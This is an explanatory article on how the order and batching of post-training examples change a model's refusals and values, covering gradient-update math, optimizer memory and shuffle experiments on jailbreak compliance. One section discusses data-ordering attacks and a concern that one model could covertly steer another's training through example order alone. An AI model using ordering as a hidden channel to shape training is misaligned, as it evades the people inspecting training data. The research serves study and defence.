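# How the order and batching of post-training data affect a model's refusals, sycophancy and values

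## What is meant by the order and grouping of post-training examples?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, mostly just continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany. After post-training, the model answers "Paris". Post-training also determines much of the model's behavior, including which requests it refuses, how readily it gives in to a user who is wrong, and what opinions it voices on contested subjects.

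The order of post-training examples is the sequence in which a model trains on them, and their grouping is which examples it trains on together. Developers may choose both deliberately or use a software library's default settings. These choices don't alter the examples themselves, but they can change the result because each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates.

### One example on its way through training

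A post-training dataset contains many examples, one of which might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a short, polite refusal for the model to imitate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code of every stage. The first post-training dataset for the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model holds about 2.27 million examples. Most of them cover mathematics, science and code, and about 90,000, or 4%, come from three safety collections.

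The training software shuffles the whole dataset once per pass and then cuts it into batches, according to a reply in *Explanation for shuffle in Dataloader*, a thread on the forum of the PyTorch software library. A batch is the group of examples whose gradients go into one update of the model. Lambert gives a batch size of 256 prompts for the post-training of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A random batch of that size from the 2.27 million would hold about ten safety examples, though some would have six and others fourteen.

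Next comes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the target answer. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual of a widely used open-source training tool, defines it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, y_t for the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, and y_{<t} for everything that precedes it, the user's request included. If the model considers the refusal unlikely, the loss is high. For examples that separate prompt from answer, the tool by default counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce the refusal and gets no practice in writing the burglar's request.

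From the loss the software computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The update moves the weights the other way. In its plainest form, with B examples in the k-th batch and a step size η, the learning rate,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_k).$$

Practical optimizers add running averages of past gradients and other refinements. In a batch of 256, the gradient from the burglary refusal is averaged with those from 255 other examples, and the refusal does not appear again until the next epoch, or pass over the data. At this batch size, an epoch of the Olmo 3 dataset would take around 8,900 updates. Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs at this stage.

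A computer's shuffle looks random, but it is determined by a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same order every time. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small models on 200,000 strings of brackets for five passes. Each pass had its own order, but one shuffle seed fixed all five, so two runs with the same seed used the strings in exactly the same order throughout training.

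A seed can control more than order, however. In many programs, the same number also determines the starting values of any newly added weights. Hugging Face's *Trainer* has a general seed, set to 42 by default, and a separate one for the data. When a paper reports results over five seeds, it's worth checking whether the seed changed only the order.

### The usual stages

Post-training normally has several stages, and what counts as an example differs between them. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes the three main stages as teaching form, taste and judgment, respectively.

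Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation of given answers, as with the refusal above.

In preference optimization an example consists of a prompt x and two answers, a preferred one y_c and a rejected one y_r. The older method first trains a separate reward model r, which scores answers so that the probability of preferring y_c is σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. As *Value Drifts* (2025) sets out, it writes the reward in terms of the language model itself:

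$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, normally the model at the start of the stage, and β is a constant. The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the two answers' scores. The resulting loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the reference copy. Since the reference copy is usually the product of the previous stage, the loss depends on earlier training.

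Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from prompts without answers. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, contrasts RL, which rewards the model's newly generated output, with DPO, which uses a fixed dataset. Two RL runs can use the same prompts in a different order and still not train on the same examples, because once their weights diverge, the models write different answers. In Olmo 3, even which prompts contribute to training depends on the state of the model, because the training code discards any prompt whose sampled answers all earned the same reward and so give no gradient. An experimenter can keep the examples exactly the same across runs in SFT and DPO, but can keep only the prompts the same in RL.

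SFT usually comes first. According to *Value Drifts*, developers put preference optimization after it to keep training stable and improve overall performance. Some recipes depart from this convention. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then a long stretch of RL, then a second stage of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally another round of RL.

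### Five choices that share a name

People who speak of "data order" may have any of five decisions in mind.

The simplest kind of order is the random shuffle within a dataset. Often nobody chooses it deliberately, and the run uses seed 42. Better-funded teams try several seeds. Lambert advises them to do this for their best few settings, because the seed can noticeably affect the final model. A released model may therefore be the best of several runs that were otherwise alike.

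The make-up of each batch is a separate matter, usually decided by an engineer who wants to save computing time. Examples in a batch differ in length, and the software pads the short ones with blank tokens to match the longest. Tools like NVIDIA's *length grouped sampler* reduce this padding by grouping examples with similar token counts. Packing, which Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes, also reduces it by fitting several short examples into one row. Engineers use these methods for efficiency, so any effect on refusals or opinions is a by-product.

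A curriculum is a deliberate sequence of training examples, usually from easy to hard, that the researcher expects will help the model learn better. It requires a difficulty score to sort the examples by. Ettinger and colleagues use the term more loosely, with "data curriculum" meaning a succession of specialised datasets used in training the base model.

That looser sense is close to block order, the order in which a model is trained on whole datasets one after another instead of mixed. Block order is often unplanned. For example, a company might download an assistant that already had its safety training elsewhere and fine-tune it on customer-service transcripts, so that safety comes first and customer service last without anyone having considered other orders. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies such situations by training models on a series of tasks, including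 question answering, summarization and code, in three different orders.

The last of the five is the order of training stages, such as SFT before DPO. The model's developer sets this order, mostly by following recipes that have worked. It is the hardest to study in isolation because moving a stage moves its training objective along with its data.

In practice, changing the order of examples can also change how they are grouped. A curriculum that sorts a dataset from easy to hard also fills each batch with examples of similar difficulty. To isolate the effect of the sequence, an experimenter could use a control that keeps the sorted batches intact but presents them in random order.

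### The outcomes and how researchers score them

Refusal means that the model declines a request. Researchers usually measure refusal of harmful requests with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Over-refusal means that the model declines a harmless request, and it is measured as the share of harmless test requests that the model declines. Good test sets for over-refusal include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

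Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In a typical test, the user objects to a correct answer or states a mistaken opinion before the model answers, and researchers count how often the model gives way. Expressed values are the positions and priorities a model conveys when it answers questions that have no agreed answer. Researchers score them by labelling the stance each answer takes. Value generalization is how training in some situations changes the values a model shows in others. To measure it, researchers ask the model questions unlike those in the training data, both before and after training, and compare its answers.

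Few teams can read all these answers, so a second model usually acts as judge. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a refusal. They collected 20 responses from each model to every prompt, because a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse once and comply the next time. They used WildGuard, a model built for safety labelling, to identify refusals, and checked it against 1,200 responses that two of the researchers had labelled without seeing WildGuard's labels. The two researchers agreed well but far from perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the uncertainty in refusal scores therefore comes from ambiguity about what counts as a refusal, which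 a better judge would not remove.

Chang and colleagues counted non-refusals, which is a looser criterion than counting harmful answers, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything a criminal could use. Scores from papers that use different criteria can't be compared directly.

### What a clean order experiment needs

To attribute a difference between two models to the order of their training examples, researchers need to train both on the same examples for the same number of updates, and repeat each arrangement with several seeds. Other settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, must also match.

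A comparison of orderings must use the same examples in every run, and stopping early can easily break this condition. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early is important for good results in preference tuning. But if a run stops partway through its first epoch, a new shuffle changes which examples the model sees, so the comparison is no longer about order alone. Adding refusals to a dataset or filtering out bad answers is data selection, which is a separate question.

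The number of updates can also change unnoticed. With packing, a batch of eight rows may contain thirty examples instead of eight, so an epoch takes far fewer updates. A packed and an unpacked run on identical data therefore differ in the number of updates as well as in which examples are grouped together.

Several seeds are necessary because scores can vary even when only the random seed changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on sets of five models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. If two block orders were each trained once, a gap of five points between them could therefore come from the seed alone. Some measures need more seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds across three training recipes.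 The unsafe-answer rate on harmful requests never differed by more than 0.023 between seeds, while over-refusal on one test differed by as much as 0.080. Very small models may vary even more. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), three seeds of a 151-million-parameter Turkish model failed a test of the model's identity 3, 9 and 18 times out of 50.

The experiment by Chang and colleagues comes close to the ideal. Their post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, and they applied two such seeds to each of 75 base models. This gives 75 comparisons between two orders, which is much stronger evidence than a single comparison would be.

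Scores taken after each training stage don't isolate the effect of order. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) evaluates the released versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful prompts. The non-reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the prompts after SFT and 3.9% at the end of training, with a rise during DPO in between. Each stage had its own data and objective, and nobody trained the same model with the stages swapped, so these results don't show that safety training should have come last.

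## Why does the same data in a different order give a different model?

Each update starts from the weights left by earlier ones, so a refusal example pushes the weights in a somewhat different direction after a thousand updates on code than it would at the start of training. If each example produced the same update wherever it appeared, order wouldn't matter, because the updates would add up to the same total.

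The size of the difference depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the length of the run. Two updates are enough to produce a difference.

### Two updates, swapped

Let A and B be two batches, say one of refusals and one of coding answers. Their gradients at the starting weights θ₀, written g_A and g_B, are the slopes of the loss for each weight. The Hessian, written H, is a table with one row and one column per weight. Multiplying it by a small movement of the weights gives the resulting change in the gradient. The Hessian is zero where the loss is a straight slope and large where the loss curves sharply.

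Training on A first, at learning rate η, moves the weights by −ηg_A. At the new position B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. After the step on B, the weights are therefore

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3),$$

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. Training on B first gives the same expression with the letters exchanged. The terms in η are identical in both orders, so they cancel in the difference. Apart from the much smaller cubic terms, what remains is

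$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \bigl( H_B g_A - H_A g_B \bigr).$$

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket. It is zero when two operations commute, that is, when they give the same result in either order. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) explains that if the brackets for every pair of datasets were zero everywhere, only the amount of data from each would matter, and developers could train on the datasets one at a time in any order. There is no reason to expect this of real networks. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, compared the formula's prediction with the actual gap in small image classifiers. The two agreed to within 1% at a learning rate of 0.01 and differed by up to 12% at 0.1.

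An example with a single weight x shows the direction of the gap. Task A has the loss ½(x−1)², which is lowest at 1, and task B has ½(x+1)², which is lowest at −1. The gradients are x−1 and x+1, and both Hessians equal 1. Start at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Training on A moves x to 0.1. B's gradient there is 1.1 instead of 1, so the second step moves x back by 0.11, to −0.01. The opposite order ends at +0.01. In both orders, x ends on the side of the task trained last, because the first step moves x away from that task's minimum and so makes the second step larger. The formula gives 0.1² × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, which matches the gap.

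Over N updates the same calculation gives

$$\theta_N = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} H_j g_k + \dots$$

The double sum contains one term for every pair of batches, and each term depends on which of the two came first. One epoch on the Olmo 3 dataset takes roughly 8,900 updates, which gives about 40 million pairs. A random shuffle puts some pairs in one order and some in the other, so much of their effect cancels. If one whole dataset comes before another, every pair with one batch from each has the same order, and the effects build up. In the one-weight example, training for fifty steps on A and then fifty on B leaves the weight at −0.99, almost at B's optimum. Alternating between A and B for a hundred steps leaves it at −0.05.

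### What an optimizer's memory adds

Few developers train language models with plain steps. Most use an optimizer with momentum, which follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one alone:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\, g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m.$$

The average m is called the momentum buffer, and its decay β is often 0.9. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, also keeps a running average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale the step for each weight. It uses a step counter to correct both averages for starting at zero.

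If the learning rate in the one-weight example is now 0.001, the two orders end 0.000002 apart with plain steps. With momentum and an empty buffer m, training on A first sets m to −0.1 and moves x to 0.0001. The step on B then changes m to 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 1.0001 = 0.01001, so x moves back only to about 0.00009. The opposite order ends at about −0.00009. The gap is now about 0.00018, ninety times the plain one, and its sign has flipped, so x ends on the side of the task trained first. This is because, when A comes first, its gradient contributes to both steps, with a total weight of 0.19, while B's contributes only to the second, with a weight of 0.10.

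This difference of 0.09 in weight doesn't depend on the learning rate, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the learning rate rather than its square. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proved this for a general class of optimizers, including AdamW, whose memory advances one step per update, however small the update. The term proportional to the learning rate vanishes in special cases, but not for typical data. For AdamW over a window of 16 updates, Sweeney calculated that a gradient's weight falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last.

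To test the theorem, Sweeney saved the full state of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B, including its optimizer buffers. From that state he replayed the same data in many orders at several learning rates and measured the variance of the results. Variance is the square of the spread, so on a logarithmic plot of variance against learning rate, the slope should be 2 if the spread is proportional to the learning rate and 4 if it is proportional to the learning rate squared. The measured slopes were 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for plain steps. In a wider set of runs, which did not all start from one saved state, AdamW's slope was only 1.20. Sweeney traced most of the shortfall to the data blocks' gradients, which differed from one another more at some learning rates than at others. Correcting for this raised the slope to 1.86.

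*Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) found that, in image classifiers, the optimizer's stored state made training more sensitive to order. Resetting the optimizer's buffers removed the added sensitivity.

However, Sweeney's result holds only within a window short enough that the weights barely move. Momentum mostly just delays the effect of a late gradient. With β at 0.9, a gradient that arrives fifty updates before the end has had more than 99% of its full effect by then. If the buffers in the example emptied with no further data, A then B would end at −0.0000001, back on B's side. For a longer run, Sweeney adds up the effects of successive windows. The total grows with the square root of the number of windows if each has its own random order, because the effects partly cancel, but it can grow in direct proportion if all windows share an order.

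The remaining noise can still determine the result of a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each and 512 AdamW updates per run. At the highest learning rate, the mixtures differed in average loss by 0.0013, while the spread between shuffles was 0.0042. Someone who trained each mixture once would have picked the wrong one 44% of the time. The differences in loss are tiny, and Sweeney did not look at what the models wrote. He used the spread to estimate how many seeds such a comparison needs.

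### Why a falling learning rate matters

The most recent data usually affect the final model most, because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which every update moves the weights to one of two fixed points, wherever they were before. The last update alone then determines the final model. Real updates overwrite far less, but at a constant learning rate, weights near a minimum keep moving with the most recent batches. Ordinary training needs a decaying learning rate to settle on a single point.

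Most training runs use a decaying learning rate. Under linear decay to zero, the first tenth of the run receives 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the total step size and the last tenth receives 0.1² = 1%. Under cosine decay, which is also common, the last tenth receives about 0.2%. No later data can overwrite the effect of the final examples, but that effect is very small.

In the one-weight example, suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over the hundred steps. If training alternates between the tasks, the weight now ends at about zero instead of −0.05. If fifty steps on A are followed by fifty on B, it ends at −0.46 instead of −0.99. Decay nearly removes the effect of fine-grained order but only weakens the effect of large blocks, because the learning rate is still fairly high during much of the second block.

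Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, found much the same in a language model. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on problems written under two incompatible conventions, both correct, and measured the share of its correct answers that followed one of the conventions. The ten arrangements of the data ranged from thorough mixing to all of one convention before the other. He trained the model on each arrangement with three seeds, once at a constant learning rate and once with cosine decay.

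Among the eight most finely mixed arrangements, the share varied by 0.22 with a constant learning rate (11.6 times the comparison's noise floor) but by only 0.04 with cosine decay (2.2 times). For blocks of 54 updates, switching schedules changed the result by 17 times the noise floor. The schedule made almost no difference when one convention came entirely before the other. Even with decay, that arrangement gave a share of 0.87, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the other nine.

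Order hardly affected whether the model could solve the problems, but it strongly affected which of two acceptable ways of answering it adopted. Across twelve arrangements, the model's total accuracy under the two conventions varied by less than 10%, while the share of answers using one convention ranged from 0.04 to 0.87. Both results are equally relevant to questions about refusals and values. A benchmark that accepted both conventions would have shown almost no difference between the arrangements.

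Chen does not conclude that order stops mattering under decay, because his experiment could not have detected small effects. The experiment also rests mainly on one model and one length of training. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did not meet the criterion he had set in advance for the effect of block length.

A falling learning rate can also waste good data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that developers often save selected data for late in training to make better use of it, but the model learns less from it if the learning rate is already small. The best data order depended on the learning-rate schedule. The measure was again loss, so it is unclear how far this applies to a refusal dataset placed at the end.

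Learning-rate decay helps preserve what a model learned earlier only within a single schedule. If a developer resets the learning rate for a new stage of training, the model can again move far from what it learned in the previous stage.

### How far the two-step formula reaches

The bracket describes two tiny updates, whereas post-training takes thousands. Researchers have tested whether it is still useful over longer runs by using it to predict which order is better. For this they need the effect on the loss of some third set of examples, E. To leading order it is

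$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2 \, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A negative result means that training on A first gives the lower loss on E. The software can compute this from the starting model without training in either order.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested the prediction on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With one plain step on each dataset, the prediction was right about which order was better in 98.1% of 480 SFT comparisons and 98.9% of 356 DPO comparisons. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73.1% for SFT and 72.2% for DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, a small Llama model was trained further on plain text from different sources, and accuracy was 81.5% with 20 steps per source and 65.3% with 50.

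The predictions were much worse with AdamW. At 20 steps per source they were right only 57.1% of the time, and a version adjusted for AdamW's memory was little better, with 59.6% right after ten steps. Most of the experiments also trained only part of the model's last layer, 1 to 2% of its parameters. A real post-training run has far more updates, usually uses AdamW and often trains every weight, so these results give little reason to trust the bracket's predictions for such a run. Sweeney suggests choosing E to represent an ability that a developer wants to protect. E could represent a set of refusals, but he did not test this.

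Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether the training order can be recovered from the finished weights. When two models had been trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, with one small step per source, he could use the bracket to tell which was which in 92% of cases across four language models. A few tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the difference. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing the training weight of ten tokens closed a median of 32% of the loss gap between the orders. However, the trace in the weights fades with further training.

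Forgetting, in which later training weakens behaviour learned earlier, is closely related to order. A model may forget some of A if it learns B afterwards, but not if it learns A last. Kwapong trained small image classifiers with plain steps on pairs of tasks and found that the rise in A's loss during training on B almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction.

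The harder test was to forecast the forgetting from the first 20 updates on B, about 5% of B's training, without keeping any of A's data. Kwapong stored a short summary of A's gradient and Hessian when training on A ended, and used the size of the bracket as a warning signal. He compared this with an established measure, the elastic weight consolidation penalty, which measures how far the weights important to A have moved.

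The results depended on how fast the model forgot. When each task had its own outputs, the average loss of accuracy was only about 1%, and the bracket ranked the runs by forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the older measure. When the tasks shared their outputs, the model lost 19 to 35 percentage points of accuracy on A. The bracket's correlations on the three datasets were 0.40, 0.78 and 0.46, and the older measure did better on two and equally well on the third. The weights had moved so far that the stored summary no longer described A's loss at the new weights.

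The bracket failed to predict forgetting in a network that had only half learned A, where its correlation with slow forgetting was −0.12. A's loss still had a steep slope there, so moving along it did damage that the bracket does not measure. The fast case is arguably the closer comparison for safety training, because language models use the same outputs for every task. But the networks were tiny, and nobody has shown that the bracket can predict lost refusals.

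### Can order itself teach a model something?

In all these experiments, order changes how much a model learns from each part of its data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that a deliberately chosen order can seriously damage training. LeDoux went further in *The Order Is The Message* (March 2026), claiming that a model can learn information contained only in the order.

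LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 hours. Each run used the same 300,000 pairs of numbers, or 0.3% of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, for up to 5,000 passes, and only the order differed. One run reshuffled the pairs before every pass, as ordinary training does, and another kept a single random order throughout. A third sorted the pairs by the remainder of their first number after division by 99, and a fourth by their answers.

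| Order of the examples | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by remainder, same order every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| Random, same order every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| Fresh shuffle every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01%, the level of chance |

More direct evidence for the claim comes from inside the model. Networks that solve this kind of task represent numbers as combinations of waves. In the run sorted by remainder, the strongest wave completed 101 cycles over the full range of 9,973 numbers, so it repeated about every 99 numbers. This matches the interval used for the sorting, which appears in no individual example. The same wave was strongest with all six seeds LeDoux tried, even though each seed also selected a different set of training pairs. However, one of the six runs stalled at 20 to 25% accuracy.

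LeDoux attributes the difference to repetition. The order of the data has small effects on the weights, which point in similar directions and add up when every pass uses the same order, but mostly cancel when the data is reshuffled for each pass. He estimates that order accounted for more than 80% of the size of each pass's average gradient in every run, including the reshuffled ones. That figure measures only the size of the order-dependent part, most of which may have no effect on what the model learns.

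The experiment also changes the contents of batches, not just their sequence. A fixed order keeps the same examples together on every pass, and sorting by remainder fills batches with related numbers. LeDoux treats contents and sequence as one thing, so his results can't show which of them produced the wave. He also ran the fresh shuffle with only one seed.

The task is unusually favorable to a fixed order. LeDoux notes that in this kind of arithmetic any fixed order contains some pattern useful for the solution, which need not be true of language. The advantage was also much smaller when data were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs available for training, every strategy he compared learned the task, including fresh shuffling, and a fixed random order was only 9 to 32% faster.

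LeDoux worries about systems in which one model chooses the training sequence for another, since inspecting the individual examples would reveal nothing unusual. His experiment makes this worry reasonable to test. But his model learned one skill over hundreds of passes in the same order, whereas post-training teaches many things at once, often in one or two passes, each in a new order. LeDoux leaves open whether anyone could steer a particular behavior of a large model by choosing the order of its data.

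## How much does a random reshuffle change what a model refuses?

Almost every training run shuffles its data at random, which is the mildest change of order. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling on refusals in 150 models. Reshuffling the data barely changed which harmful prompts a model tended to answer, but it shifted how often the model answered them overall, typically by a few percentage points.

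### How the experiment worked

Chang and colleagues used 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection, each with one billion parameters. The models were pretrained on 25 selections of text, called data recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. A pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same post-training twice, with a different shuffle seed each time.

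Post-training began with two epochs of SFT on about 866,000 examples, 13% of them safety data, followed by one epoch of DPO on about 378,000 pairs of answers. The seed could affect only the order of the examples, because the models had no newly added weights and the researchers had turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Its score on a prompt is the share of those responses that were not refusals. Two models with similar scores across the prompts tend to refuse the same ones.

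Twenty answers give only a rough score. A model that complies half the time might do so 8 times in one set of 20 and 12 times in the next, so even two identical models would get somewhat different lists. Chang and colleagues removed this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \, \rho_b}}$$

Here r_ab is the ordinary correlation between the scores of models a and b. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The reliability ρ_a measures how consistent model a's scores are from one set of its answers to another. To estimate it, the researchers correlated the scores from the odd-numbered answers with those from the even-numbered ones, then adjusted the result because each half had only ten answers.

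In the most closely studied recipe, pairs of models trained from the same base model on different shuffles of the data had an average ordinary correlation of 0.930. Dividing that by their average reliability, about 0.945, gives a noise-corrected correlation of 0.984.

### Which prompts a model answers

The average over all 25 recipes was also 0.984. The table compares this with the effect of changing the pretraining run or the recipe. "Nearly always" means at least 90% of the time, and "opposite extremes" means one model answered a prompt at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%.

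| Difference between the two models | Corrected correlation | Prompts one model nearly always answers that the other does too | Prompts at opposite extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.0004% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.4% |

Across 240,825 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models, a reshuffle turned a prompt that one model reliably refused into one that the other reliably answered only once. The 75% is compatible with a correlation of 0.984 because a prompt drops out of the "nearly always" group if its score slips from 90% to 85%. Some of those slips are noise from having only 20 answers.

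Small changes can still alter which jailbreak template works best. Some of the prompts combine a harmful request with one of 91 standard jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on a model was still the best after a reshuffle in 67% of pairs, but after a new pretraining run in only 27%.

The gap between 0.984 and 1 is small but real. Chang and colleagues trained twelve of the models again in the same order, changing only how the software divided the work among the GPUs. This changed how the calculations were rounded, and the final weights were about a quarter as far apart as those from two different shuffles. The corrected correlation was 0.9999 (interval 0.9988 to 1.0012). Rounding therefore had no visible effect on which prompts the models answered, while a new order had a slight effect.

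Pretraining was far less repeatable. When the researchers repeated the pretraining of one base model with the same starting weights and text order, assistants built on different runs had an average correlation of only 0.844. Most of the difference between pretraining runs therefore arises even when the text order stays the same.

### How often a model answers

Averaging each model's scores into one overall rate gives a different result. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in these rates to the data recipe (interval 12 to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16 to 59%) and 19% to the shuffle (11 to 37%).

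The shuffle contributed a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, compared with 2.7 for the pretraining run and 3.5 for the recipe. Two shuffles of the same base model would therefore typically differ by about three points. The data don't establish that the pretraining run affects the overall rate more than the shuffle does, because the interval for the difference between their variances includes zero.

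The shares also depend on the test. The shuffle's share rose to 28% when a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, labelled the answers. It was 9% for harmful requests without a jailbreak and 16% for harmless requests.

For one recipe, the researchers used four shuffles per base model instead of two. The ranges below show how much the rates moved when only the order changed, with WildGuard as the judge.

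| Base model | Jailbreak prompts answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9–51.2% | 22.1–24.8% | 35.8–43.4% |
| 2 | 46.8–50.6% | 27.6–29.5% | 25.9–31.2% |
| 3 | 46.3–51.0% | 26.7–27.7% | 31.4–32.7% |

Over-refusal changed most in the first two base models and hardly at all in the third. The refusal rates are so high because many of the harmless requests were deliberately difficult.

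Reordering only the DPO data can have a similar effect. In a separate check on OLMo 2 1B, another model, Chang and colleagues ran DPO on the same SFT checkpoint with the data in three orders. The resulting models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7% of the prompts in a hard over-refusal test. Repeating the first order gave 36.7%, so the gap of more than seven points between the first and third orders is well above the noise from rerunning the training.

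### Why the two results are compatible

The correlation between two models' answer rates doesn't show whether one model answers every prompt more often by the same amount. Suppose a model answers three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and the same model trained on reshuffled data answers them 15%, 45% and 75% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second model answers each prompt five percentage points more often.

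The two results also concern variation of very different sizes. Within one of these models, scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 35 points, while the models' overall rates have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The shuffle can therefore cause a noticeable part of the variation between models but very little of the variation between prompts. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 1.5% of the variation in a single model's scores across prompts, compared with 16.2% for the pretraining run.

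This pattern would make sense if a shuffle mainly changed a model's general readiness to refuse. The second base model in the table fits this explanation well. Its four shuffles rank in the same order on all three kinds of prompt, so the version that answered the most jailbreak prompts also answered the most plain harmful requests and refused the fewest harmless ones. The first base model's shuffles rank in the same order on plain harmful and harmless requests, but not on jailbreaks. The third base model shows no clear pattern.

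Chang and colleagues found similar evidence when they slightly weakened or strengthened a refusal-related signal in one model's internal activity, by the same amount on every prompt. The overall refusal rate differed by 14 points between the two settings, yet the scores in each still had a corrected correlation of about 0.99 with those of the unaltered model. A uniform shift in the tendency to refuse can therefore change the overall rate while leaving the scores highly correlated, but the researchers did not test whether reshuffling affects refusals through this signal.

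In other tasks, a model's average score can vary less between seeds than its individual answers do. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on standard language tests with five seeds. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was about 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two versions of the model gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. A change in how readily a model refuses, by contrast, moves many answers in the same direction, so it changes the average too.

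### How far to trust the numbers

WildGuard, the judge model, overstated how often the models complied. Chang and colleagues labelled 400 answers from the 150 models by hand and estimated that 30% of answers were not refusals, whereas WildGuard's labels gave 55%. Nearly all of WildGuard's errors were refusals it had labelled as compliance. Correcting for this lowers the average compliance rate over all models from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0 to 32.4%.

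The correction also roughly halves the differences between shuffles, measured in points, but the shuffle's share of the variance hardly changes (19% with the correction and 18% without). The correction assumes that WildGuard makes the same kinds of errors on every model. If one shuffle led a model to phrase its refusals in a way that WildGuard often misread, part of the shuffle's apparent effect would come from labelling errors.

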